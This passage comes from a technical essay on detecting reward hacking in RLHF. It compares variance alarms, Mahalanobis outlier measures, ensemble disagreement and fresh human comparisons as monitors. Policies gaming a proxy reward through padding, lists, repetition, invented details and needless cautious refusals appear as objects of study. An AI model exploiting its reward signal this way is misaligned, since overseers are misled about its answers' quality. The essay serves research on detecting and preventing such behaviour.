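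These figures apply when exactly 1% of the starting policy's answers exceed the threshold. If the developer estimated the threshold from 2,000 answers, the true share could easily be 1.4%, and the false-alarm rate over 100 checks would then be about 40% instead of 2%. With 20,000 answers, the true share would usually be within 0.15 percentage points of 1%. Calculating a last-layer variance takes little compute, so a large baseline sample is practical.

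The calculation covers only alarms that arise by chance. Training is meant to change the policy, so the share above the threshold is likely to rise in good runs as well as bad ones. A developer also needs to know how often the alarm fires while gold reward is still rising, which they can learn only from experiments with such runs.

### The Mahalanobis outlier probability

The closest published equivalent to this alarm is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). It is the share of the policy's answers that lie unusually far from the starting policy's answers in the reward model's internal representation.

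The reward model, called InfoRM, has an information bottleneck. An encoder compresses each answer into a random vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network turns the vector into a reward. Training maximises, on average over comparisons,

log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser) − β × (KL cost of winner + KL cost of loser).

The KL penalty is the divergence between the distribution of the answer's vector and a standard normal distribution. Each detail the encoder keeps increases this penalty, so training favours details that help predict preferences.

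For an answer with vector s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors. The distance measures each deviation against the usual spread in that direction. If the vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if a distance as large as its own would have a probability below 0.01. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for the starting policy's answers and the threshold is 168.

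This threshold is sensitive to errors in Σ. If the estimated variances are 10% too small, the test flags about 8% of the starting policy's own answers instead of 1%. Miao and colleagues remove outlying answers from the starting sample to make it closer to normal, which tends to make the estimated variances too small. Setting the threshold at a percentile of D² in an unfiltered sample would avoid the problem.

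The researchers trained policies from four language models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and examined their answers on 15 data sets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward hacking if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution or strayed far from the question. In every combination of model and data set, the hacked answers were much further from the starting policy's answers than the trained policy's normal answers were.

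When policies optimised an ordinary reward model, the outlier share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Their win rates against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. Miao and colleagues also used the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. On two data sets, the resulting policies had higher win rates than policies trained with a KL penalty.

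The study compares hacked and normal answers from the same trained policy, which is a strength because it rules out training time as the explanation for the difference. However, repetition, refusal and irrelevance are conspicuous faults that change the form of an answer, and a fluent answer with an invented fact would count as normal under GPT-4's instructions. The paper plots its detection results but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It also reports a low share of outliers when training penalises the distance itself, but this is not independent evidence that the penalty prevented hacking.

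### How the distance relates to a Laplace variance

Under strong assumptions, the squared distance is proportional to the variance from a linear-head Laplace posterior. Let h be an answer's features, so that its reward is θᵀh. With a weak prior, the plain variance of the reward difference between this answer and an average starting answer is

(h − μ)ᵀA⁻¹(h − μ), where A = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ

and zᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i. In an appendix, Miao and colleagues assume that both answers in each comparison are independent draws from the starting policy. The covariance of zᵢ is then 2Σ. If the weights p(1 − p) have mean w and are unrelated to the features, A is about 2wMΣ, and

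plain Laplace variance ≈ D²/(2wM).

With 10,000 evenly matched comparisons, w is 0.25 and the variance is D²/5,000. The reward of an answer at the 128-dimensional threshold then has a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for a typical starting answer. *RewardUQ* omits the weights, which would make the variance D²/(2M).

A similar step gives the sandwich. If the squared label errors have mean v and are also unrelated to the features, B is about 2vMΣ, and

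sandwich variance ≈ vD²/(2w²M).

Under these assumptions, the distance, the plain variance and the sandwich variance rank answers in the same order, so the same percentile threshold would flag the same answers for all three. The sandwich variance can do better only if the model's misfit is worse in some directions than in others.

Real comparisons break these assumptions in several ways. For example, both answers in a pair usually respond to the same prompt, so zᵢ reflects only variation within prompts, while Σ also includes variation between them. Suppose that a feature measuring technical vocabulary has a variance of 9 between prompts and 1 within them. If an answer to an average prompt is 3 units more technical than usual, it adds only 3²/(9 + 1) = 0.9 to D², which is unremarkable. Using only the variance within prompts, it would add 3²/1 = 9. A Laplace alarm that uses a reference answer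 to the same prompt could therefore detect jargon that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

The distance also depends on the starting policy's answers, while the Laplace variance depends on the answers that annotators compared. If annotators compared many answers from a stronger model, similar answers may have narrow error bars even though the starting policy never writes them. Because the distance uses no labels, it cannot show where the reward model predicts preferences badly. InfoRM has a non-linear decoder, so the algebra for a linear head describes it only loosely.

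Most Laplace posteriors would use the features of an ordinary reward model, where the distance may work less well. Miao and colleagues plotted the ordinary and InfoRM representations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In the ordinary representation, answers were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. The researchers conclude that their outlier measure applies only to InfoRM's representation. Because t-SNE distorts distances, comparing detection rates between them would be better evidence. Still, the result suggests that the bottleneck matters at least as much as the choice of covariance.

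### Does uncertainty follow the gap between proxy and gold?

Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty computed from the last layer of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO, on both dialogue and summarisation. They also tested an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to roughly match the single model's total size. On summarisation, the ensemble's uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix this.

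But both of the ordinary PPO runs over-optimised, so we cannot tell from them whether the uncertainty would have stayed low in a run that kept improving. The uncertainty stayed stable under AdvPO, but AdvPO penalises it.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured ensemble disagreement in policies trained with different degrees of caution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on comparisons, with a penalty for departing from the original model set at three different strengths. They then trained each resulting policy further against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward.

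| Penalty strength in the first stage | Mean standard deviation across the ensemble | Cumulative gap between proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and the gap increased together across the three settings, but three settings would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Between the middle and highest settings, the gap more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%, so a threshold on average disagreement would hardly distinguish those two policies. The paper gives no figures for the correlation between disagreement and the gap over time, describing it only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

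The measure of the gap is also questionable. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by the size of its initial value, subtract the true reward from the proxy, and add up only the positive gaps. Most gaps were negative, and at the lowest penalty strength the gap reached about −3 million. The formula would give such a value if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later one had 36% correct, because it would then divide the true reward by about one ten-millionth. The order of the cumulative gaps may therefore come from the rescaling.

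Disagreement within the ensemble rose with penalty strength, even though the policies' answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data (the mean cosine distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163). Disagreement therefore depends on more than distance from the data. It can also fail to rise on unfamiliar data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* compared ordinary chat with five specialised data sets that differed from the training data, and found that two ensemble-type baselines gave nearly the same uncertainty for all of them.

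Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can mislead. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with a part common to all judges, of variance V_c, and an independent part of variance V_i. Then

average disagreement = V_i(J − 1)/J,

error variance of the average score = V_c + V_i/J.

Suppose five judges share a common error with variance V_c = 1, and each also has an independent error with variance V_i = 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.08, and the error variance of their average score is 1.02. With V_c = 0.02 and V_i = 1, disagreement rises to 0.80 while the error variance falls to 0.22. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore be more likely to go off for the more accurate ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to identify the common error.

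None of these studies reports how often a variance alarm catches over-optimisation or how often it goes off by mistake, and no well-known study from 2025 or 2026 appears to either. Detection rates are available for language models that read answers and look for hacking, which take much more compute to run than a variance alarm. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, the best three had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.82 and wrongly flagged 35% of normal answers at the common threshold.

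### Unfamiliar answers can be better answers

An alarm is hard to interpret mainly because variance measures how uncertain an answer's reward remains given the comparisons, not how bad the answer is. The variance gᵀCg is calculated from the answer's features and the training comparisons, without using people's true opinion of the answer.

A policy that has improved may also write unfamiliar answers. Suppose the starting policy never checks its arithmetic, and reinforcement learning teaches it to do so. If the training comparisons contain few such checks, the reward variance will be high for answers that include them, and the alarm will fire on some of the best answers. Using the alarm to restrict the policy to familiar kinds of answers would prevent this improvement as well as the exploits.

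Even a fairly sensitive alarm may be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose that 20% of training runs over-optimise, and that the alarm fires in 90% of those runs but also in 60% of the runs that keep improving. Only 27% of alarms would then come from runs that over-optimise.

In a single over-optimised run, variance and the gap between proxy and gold reward both tend to grow with training time, as do KL divergence and answer length. A correlation between variance and the gap may therefore only reflect training time. Miao and colleagues avoid this problem for conspicuous faults by making their comparison within one policy, but no comparable result exists for a Laplace or sandwich variance.

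### A fair test of the sandwich

A fair test needs policies that have moved equally far from the starting policy, only some of which have over-optimised. Researchers could train several policies on a proxy until gold reward falls, and train a control group on the gold reward itself. They would save checkpoints from both groups at the same KL divergences, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats, and apply the same proxy's error bars to all of them. If variance reflects only how unfamiliar the outputs are, the alarm should fire about equally often in both groups.

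Policies trained directly on gold reward may produce unusual answers that no proxy would encourage. A second control group could therefore consist of policies trained on proxies fitted to more or better comparisons, because gold reward keeps rising for longer when training on such proxies. Each policy's error bars would need to come from the proxy it was trained on.

If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the proxy can represent the gold reward, the sandwich and plain variances will be almost equal. Noise-free labels can make the sandwich variance too small, as in the example of the unanimous phrase. A better design would simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes, then repeat the experiment with correctly specified labels as a check. The sandwich correction should help when the annotators differ and make no difference in the check.

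The choice of gold score can also affect the result. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the gold score cannot be distinguished from an error common to all judges. In their experiments, two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an alarm could appear to work when tested against one judge but not the other. The test should include some tasks with checkable answers and use at least two different gold scores for the rest.

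Several simpler signals might do as well as the sandwich, and the test should include them all.

| Competing signal | Conclusion if the sandwich does better |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Variance contains more than the distance moved (KL should score about 0.5 when the groups match) |
| Answer length | The alarm detects more than long answers |
| Mahalanobis distance | The comparisons add information to the starting policy's answers |
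| Plain Laplace variance | The gradient variance J adds information to the curvature |
| Ensemble disagreement | One reward model can replace several |

The main score would be the AUROC for distinguishing over-optimised from control policies at each KL divergence. *RH-Detect* gives a reason to calculate it separately for each data set. If hacked answers come mostly from one source and normal answers from another, a detector can get a high pooled score by telling the sources apart. The researchers should also set each alarm's threshold so that at most 5% of control runs ever trigger it, then report the share of over-optimised runs that it catches.

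Timing needs a separate score, because an alarm that fires too early also misses out on reward. Under the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, stopping at either a quarter or 2.25 times the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks gives up 25% of the possible gain. Timing can be scored by the gold reward at the moment of the alarm, as a percentage of its peak, because this is lower whether the alarm fires too early or too late.

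To measure the alarm's timing, researchers must locate the peak in gold reward accurately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the final checkpoint can reveal a shortcut but not when the policy began to use it. The paper recommends measuring how common the shortcut is at widely spaced checkpoints, then closely examining the region where it rises. The same search would work for the peak.

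The experiment would need many runs. With 20 over-optimised runs and 20 controls, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, and a single false alarm among the controls is a false-alarm rate of 5%. Hundreds of runs would be feasible with small language models. The comparison between the sandwich and plain variances is more precise than these figures suggest, because both alarms use the same answers. But the comparison would be uninformative if the two alarms nearly always flagged the same answers, so researchers should check how often they differ before training any policies.

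## Errors the posterior cannot show, and evidence that can

Even if an experiment showed that sandwich variances usually rise when policies over-optimise, we could not use them to learn what people think of answers that no annotator has compared. The same is true of every error bar, penalty and alarm calculated from the training comparisons alone.

### Two populations that give the same data

The argument compares two imaginary populations of annotators, A and B.

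1. A and B have identical preferences between all answers that can occur in the training comparisons. They differ only on answers that never occur there. In the length example, both give lengths 0, 1 and 2 utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, but four extra paragraphs are worth 3 to A and −1 to B.
2. Training comparisons from A and B therefore have the same distribution, and so do the fitted parameters. The best-fitting parameter θ*, H and J are identical. Held-out calibration, White's test and the split-half check also give the same results.
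3. A policy trained on the proxy reward learns to write the same answers in both cases, and those answers get the same error bars.
4. The four-paragraph answer is a real improvement for A. For B it is worse than a minimal answer.
5. An alarm that depends only on these quantities fires equally often in both cases. If it catches the over-optimised policy 90% of the time for B, it raises a false alarm about the good policy 90% of the time for A.

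The argument also works for answers that are merely very rare. Suppose one comparison in a million includes an answer on which A and B differ. A set of 10,000 comparisons then contains no such answer 99% of the time, so the alarm's chance of firing differs by at most one percentage point between A and B.

A variance alarm detects unfamiliar answers, so it could still be right more often than wrong if most of the unfamiliar answers that policies learn to write are bad. But the training comparisons give no information about how often such answers are bad.

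### Freedman's objection

David Freedman made a related objection to sandwich standard errors in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006, reprinted 2009). If a model is nearly right, so are the ordinary standard errors, and the sandwich helps little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance but leaves the bias uncorrected, and the fitted parameters are probably meaningless, "except perhaps as descriptive statistics". King and Roberts have a similar worry, and advise researchers to revise a model whose ordinary and sandwich standard errors disagree.

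Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, defend the best-fitting parameter by separating how a quantity is defined from whether it is meaningful for a given set of data. A straight line fitted to a curve has a well-defined slope, and an analyst may want to keep that slope as a summary even after a test has rejected the straight line.

In the companion paper on linear regression, Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income, land use and other variables. The sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the classical ones, but were within 6% of those from a bootstrap. The coefficient for industrial land was 2.8 standard errors from zero using the classical estimate, but only 1.5 to 1.6 using the sandwich or bootstrap. The sandwich therefore gave a realistic measure of how much the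 slope would vary between samples, although nobody had reason to think the relationship was linear.

For reward models, the defence works best before optimisation. In the length example, θ* = 0.695 is a fair summary of preferences among short answers and ranks lengths 0, 1 and 2 correctly, so it could be used to choose among the starting policy's answers. When a policy writes four extra paragraphs, scoring its answers with θ* means predicting preferences for answers that θ* does not summarise, and Freedman's exception for descriptive statistics no longer applies.

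### Assumptions about unseen answers

To distinguish A from B, a developer needs either labels for the unseen answers or an assumption that connects those answers to the training data. The strongest such assumption, that the reward model is correct, rules out both populations in the length example.

A weaker assumption is that each extra paragraph can change utility only by a limited amount. If the limit is 1.1, four paragraphs have a utility between −1.0 and 3.4. This range includes both B's true utility of −1 and the proxy reward of 2.78. Ruling out the proxy reward would take a limit below 0.79, but the limit must be at least 1 because the first paragraph alone adds 1.

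*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on old comparisons and keeps adapting it to the policy's latest answers during PPO. In the paper's experiment, this sped up training and gave better results on a separate set of prompts. The adaptation can help if whatever predicted preferences among the old answers still does so among the new ones. It would not help with B, whose preference about length reverses outside the training data.

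Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels. They treat over-optimisation as a consequence of the fact that a misspecified model has a different θ* for each policy's answers. To estimate the θ* for the current policy π, they refit the reward model with each old comparison weighted by

[π(winner) × π(loser)]/[π_ref(winner) × π_ref(loser)],

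where π_ref is the starting policy that generated the answers. Comparisons between answers that the current policy often writes then count for more. Because refitting after every update would be too expensive, the method does it in a few stages. It outperformed standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

The method requires that the old comparisons include enough answers like the new ones. Ackermann and colleagues note that the weights are always finite because a language model gives every answer some probability, but their bound on the refitted model's error is proportional to the largest weight, which can be very large. Suppose the policy learns to write only one kind of answer, which made up 1% of the starting policy's answers. Each such answer is now 100 times as probable, so a pair of them has a weight of 10,000 and every other pair has a weight of zero. Only one pair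 in 10,000 consists of two such answers, so a refit on 10,000 comparisons would depend on one label on average, and on none 37% of the time. This can happen even though the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only 4.6 nats, less than the usual formula gives for best-of-1,000 sampling.

### Estimators that tolerate a wrong preference model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people prefer a policy's answers to the starting policy's. Their estimator begins with the win rate that a preference model predicts. It then adds a correction from the training comparisons, which is the average of

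½(w₁ − w₂)(t − p).

As before, p is the model's predicted probability and t is the annotator's label. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the ratios π/π_ref for the two answers. If the preference model is right, t − p averages to zero for every pair, so errors in the weights add no bias. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction cancels the model's bias. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

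One test of the estimate used a policy trained to write positive film reviews, which had a true win rate of 68.1%. The preference model was made wrong by replacing its output with random numbers, and the weights were made wrong by using a language model without fine-tuning. The estimate was much more accurate with one of these faults than with both. When policies were trained to maximise the estimated win rate, GPT-4o preferred their dialogue answers to those of a PPO policy 57% of the time, although both methods used the same Bradley-Terry model.

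This estimator uses old comparisons more efficiently than refitting does, because only one answer in a pair has to resemble the policy's. In the example of a policy that writes only one kind of answer, 10,000 comparisons contain about 200 answers of that kind, and the estimated win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If only one answer in 10,000 were of that kind, the comparisons would contain about two, and the standard error would be about 32 points. This is why the proof assumes a limit on π/π_ref. If the comparisons contain no such answers, they cannot correct the model's prediction about them.

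A second method from an overlapping group of researchers reduces the variance of the fitted reward model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, first train a more flexible preference model on the same comparisons. They then fit the reward model to the sum of three terms:

- the usual loss on the labelled pairs
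- minus the loss that the flexible model expects on those same pairs
- plus the loss that the flexible model expects on newly generated pairs from the starting policy

The last two terms cancel on average, so θ* does not change, but together they remove some of the variation due to which answers the starting policy happened to produce. Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance of the fitted parameters in large samples if the reward model is misspecified and the flexible model is accurate.

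The reduction comes from the second term in the earlier decomposition of J, E[(q − p)²∇Δ∇Δᵀ]. This term is only 0.9% of J in the length example, so the error bars would hardly change, but it is all of J in a gold-model experiment without label noise, where the reduction could be large.

On a dialogue data set, a GPT judge preferred the method's answers to those of eight other methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the researchers lacked the exact policy that generated the training answers. These results are for the trained policies and do not test the error bars. The method reduces estimation error, but the approximation error at θ* remains.

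### Errors that all judges share

An argument much like the one about populations A and B applies to ensembles. Afrin and Shihab model each judge's score for an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. As explained earlier, disagreement between judges does not reveal any part of that error that they all share.

Scores alone cannot reveal this shared error. If h is any function of the answer that averages zero over the candidate answers, we can add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any score or the disagreement between judges. For example, three judges might score a padded answer at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. Its quality could be 3, with errors of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, or −1, with errors of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would not tell us which is true.

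Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from choosing the highest-scoring of K answers. Let z be the error in the ensemble's average score, and suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. For any positive λ, the expected largest error is at most

(1/λ) log(K × e^(λ²v/2)) = (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The best choice of λ is √(2 log K/v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ average prompt offset + √(2v log K).

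Without the offset, the bound is 2.4 standard deviations for K = 16 and 4.3 for K = 12,500. The second figure is close to the 3.9 standard deviations given earlier for 12,500 equally good answers with normal errors. The chosen answer's true quality is below the best candidate's by at most twice the bound without the offset.

The bound grows slowly with K, but a developer can't calculate it from the judges' scores because v includes the shared error. Knowing the error's variance is also not enough if the error has heavy tails. Suppose all answers are equally good, but one in 1,000 contains an exploit that raises its score by 10. The error variance is then 0.1, and for K = 1,000 the formula gives 1.2, but 63% of searches over 1,000 answers find the exploit, so the average overstatement is 6.3. For policies that learn from earlier scores, the guarantee requires the errors to stay well behaved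 at each step, and training can break this condition.

The paper's audits of real reward models found large shared errors. A panel of four reward models from three model families reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. Another audit used five reward models to choose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. On average, using all five gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

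None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five scores was reliably better than the plain average. With 32 candidates, penalising disagreement or taking the lowest score picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the average, a difference of one problem out of 120. The test could easily miss a real difference, because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

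### Flaws that every ensemble member rewarded

An earlier study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found specific flaws that whole ensembles rewarded. Gleave and Irving had suspected that ensemble members are too similar when they start from the same pretrained model. In response, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each copy, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model.

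Pretraining the ensemble members separately helped. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, best-of-n beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. But reinforcement learning still produced outputs with flaws that all ensemble members rewarded.

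- Assistant answers: the share containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the training comparisons.
- Summaries trained on human preferences: their length doubled, and so did a measure of copying, the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in the summary and the original post, with gaps allowed.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy: they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

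About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons contained lists, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour them. Annotators did prefer slightly longer summaries, and the policy greatly exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain about close decisions but can be too confident far from the training data. A policy can move to answers where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

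One suggestion is to use methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data. A Laplace variance does this to some extent, but it might well miss the lists, because the policy's fault was to write common kinds of answer far too often. Lists appear in 8% of the training answers, so a list alone would probably not take an answer's variance past a threshold set at the 99th percentile.

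Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. They detected more over-optimisation with PaLM 2. A gold model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy can share its errors, and the experiment then understates over-optimisation.

### Testing the proxy on the policy's own answers

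New human comparisons can test the proxy on answers that the old comparisons did not cover. Annotators compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on a random sample of prompts. For each pair, the proxy predicts the probability that the trained policy's answer wins, and the average of these predictions should match the fraction of comparisons that the trained policy wins.

For a predicted win rate p₀ and a true win rate p₁, the number of labels needed is approximately

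n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]².

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error. The table applies the formula to a predicted win rate of 80%.

| True win rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 109 |
| 75% | about 420 |

With 29 labels, the developer would reject the proxy's prediction if the trained policy won 19 comparisons or fewer. Large errors can be detected with fewer labels. In the length example, the proxy predicts that four extra paragraphs will beat a minimal answer 94% of the time, while the true figure is 27%. With three labels, the developer would reject the prediction if at most one favoured the long answer, which happens 82% of the time at the true rate and 1% of the time if the proxy is right.

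The sample sizes assume independent labels, and 29 labels from two annotators carry less information than 29 from different people. A developer who tests at every checkpoint also needs a stricter threshold, as with the variance alarm. If annotators compare only answers flagged by an alarm, the result applies only to those answers.

New labels also reflect annotators' limitations. If annotators can't tell invented detail from true detail, they may prefer the invented version, and the proxy's prediction will pass the test. The test would then confirm that the proxy predicts annotators' choices, but not that the answers are good.

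### Refitting to see whether θ* has moved

The same new labels can show which part of the reward model has failed. By the definition in *Models as Approximations II*, a well-specified parameter does not depend on where the data come from. A developer can therefore fit the same linear head to the new comparisons alone and compare the two results. If θ̂_old and θ̂_new are the fitted parameters, C_old and C_new their sandwich covariances, and g a feature difference of interest, the test statistic is

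gᵀ(θ̂_new − θ̂_old)/√(gᵀ(C_old + C_new)g).

A value beyond about ±2 is evidence that the best-fitting reward difference has changed. The sandwich is the right covariance here because the test concerns the two best-fitting parameters and should remain valid when the model is wrong.

In the length example, suppose annotators compare 50 answers of length 4 with minimal ones. The new best-fitting parameter solves σ(4θ) = σ(−1), so it is −0.25, compared with 0.695 before. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.080 and the old one 0.016, so the estimates typically differ by about 12 standard errors. The developer can also tell from the change of sign that the policy has exploited length.

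A last layer with 2,048 features is too large to refit on a few hundred labels. The developer can instead keep the old parameters and fit a single multiplier c:

P(y beats y′) = σ(c × [r(y) − r(y′)]).

For a linear head without a prior, the best c on the original distribution of comparisons is 1, because otherwise rescaling θ* would lower the expected loss. A value clearly different from 1 on the new comparisons therefore means θ* has moved. In the length example, c would be −0.36. If the developer refits all the features, the prior for the new fit should be centred on θ̂_old, because a prior centred on zero would pull the new estimate away from the old one even if nothing had changed.

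θ* can change without the policy getting worse. In the citation example, the best-fitting reward per source falls from 1.10 to 0.11 when annotators compare ten-source answers with unsourced ones, but they still prefer the ten-source answers 75% of the time. The win rate shows whether the new answers are better, and the refit shows how the reward model misrepresents them.

### Two independent measures of quality

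Estimating the size of the proxy's errors, not just detecting them, requires an outside measure of quality, or anchor, such as a gold model or a human rating. With only one anchor, its noise looks like error in the proxy. If the proxy's error is e and the anchor's is η, their scores differ by e − η. When the errors are independent, the variance of that difference is Var(e) + Var(η).

Afrin and Shihab remove the extra term by using two anchors. If the anchors' errors η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of e, then

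Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e).

In the simulation, the true error variance was 0.625 and each anchor had a noise variance of 1. The estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two. With real data, one can apply the formula to differences between two answers to the same prompt and halve the result. Taking differences cancels any offset for the prompt.

Independence matters more than the number of anchors. If the proxy and both anchors overrate lists by the same amount, that error cancels in both differences and does not appear in the estimate. Two reward models trained on the same preference data are therefore poor anchors, even if they come from different companies.

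The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab used it to bound the error variance from above for mathematics problems, with an exact answer check as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The median variance estimate was 0.017, but with only 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. All the resulting limits on overstatement were as wide as the scoring scale permitted. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, far more than the 29 labels that can expose a 20-point error in a predicted win rate.

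Exact answer checks make good anchors where they exist, because they have almost no error. For open-ended answers, a developer could have annotators compare the answers and specialists separately check the factual claims. Specialists who look up each claim are less likely to be impressed by the invented details that impress annotators.
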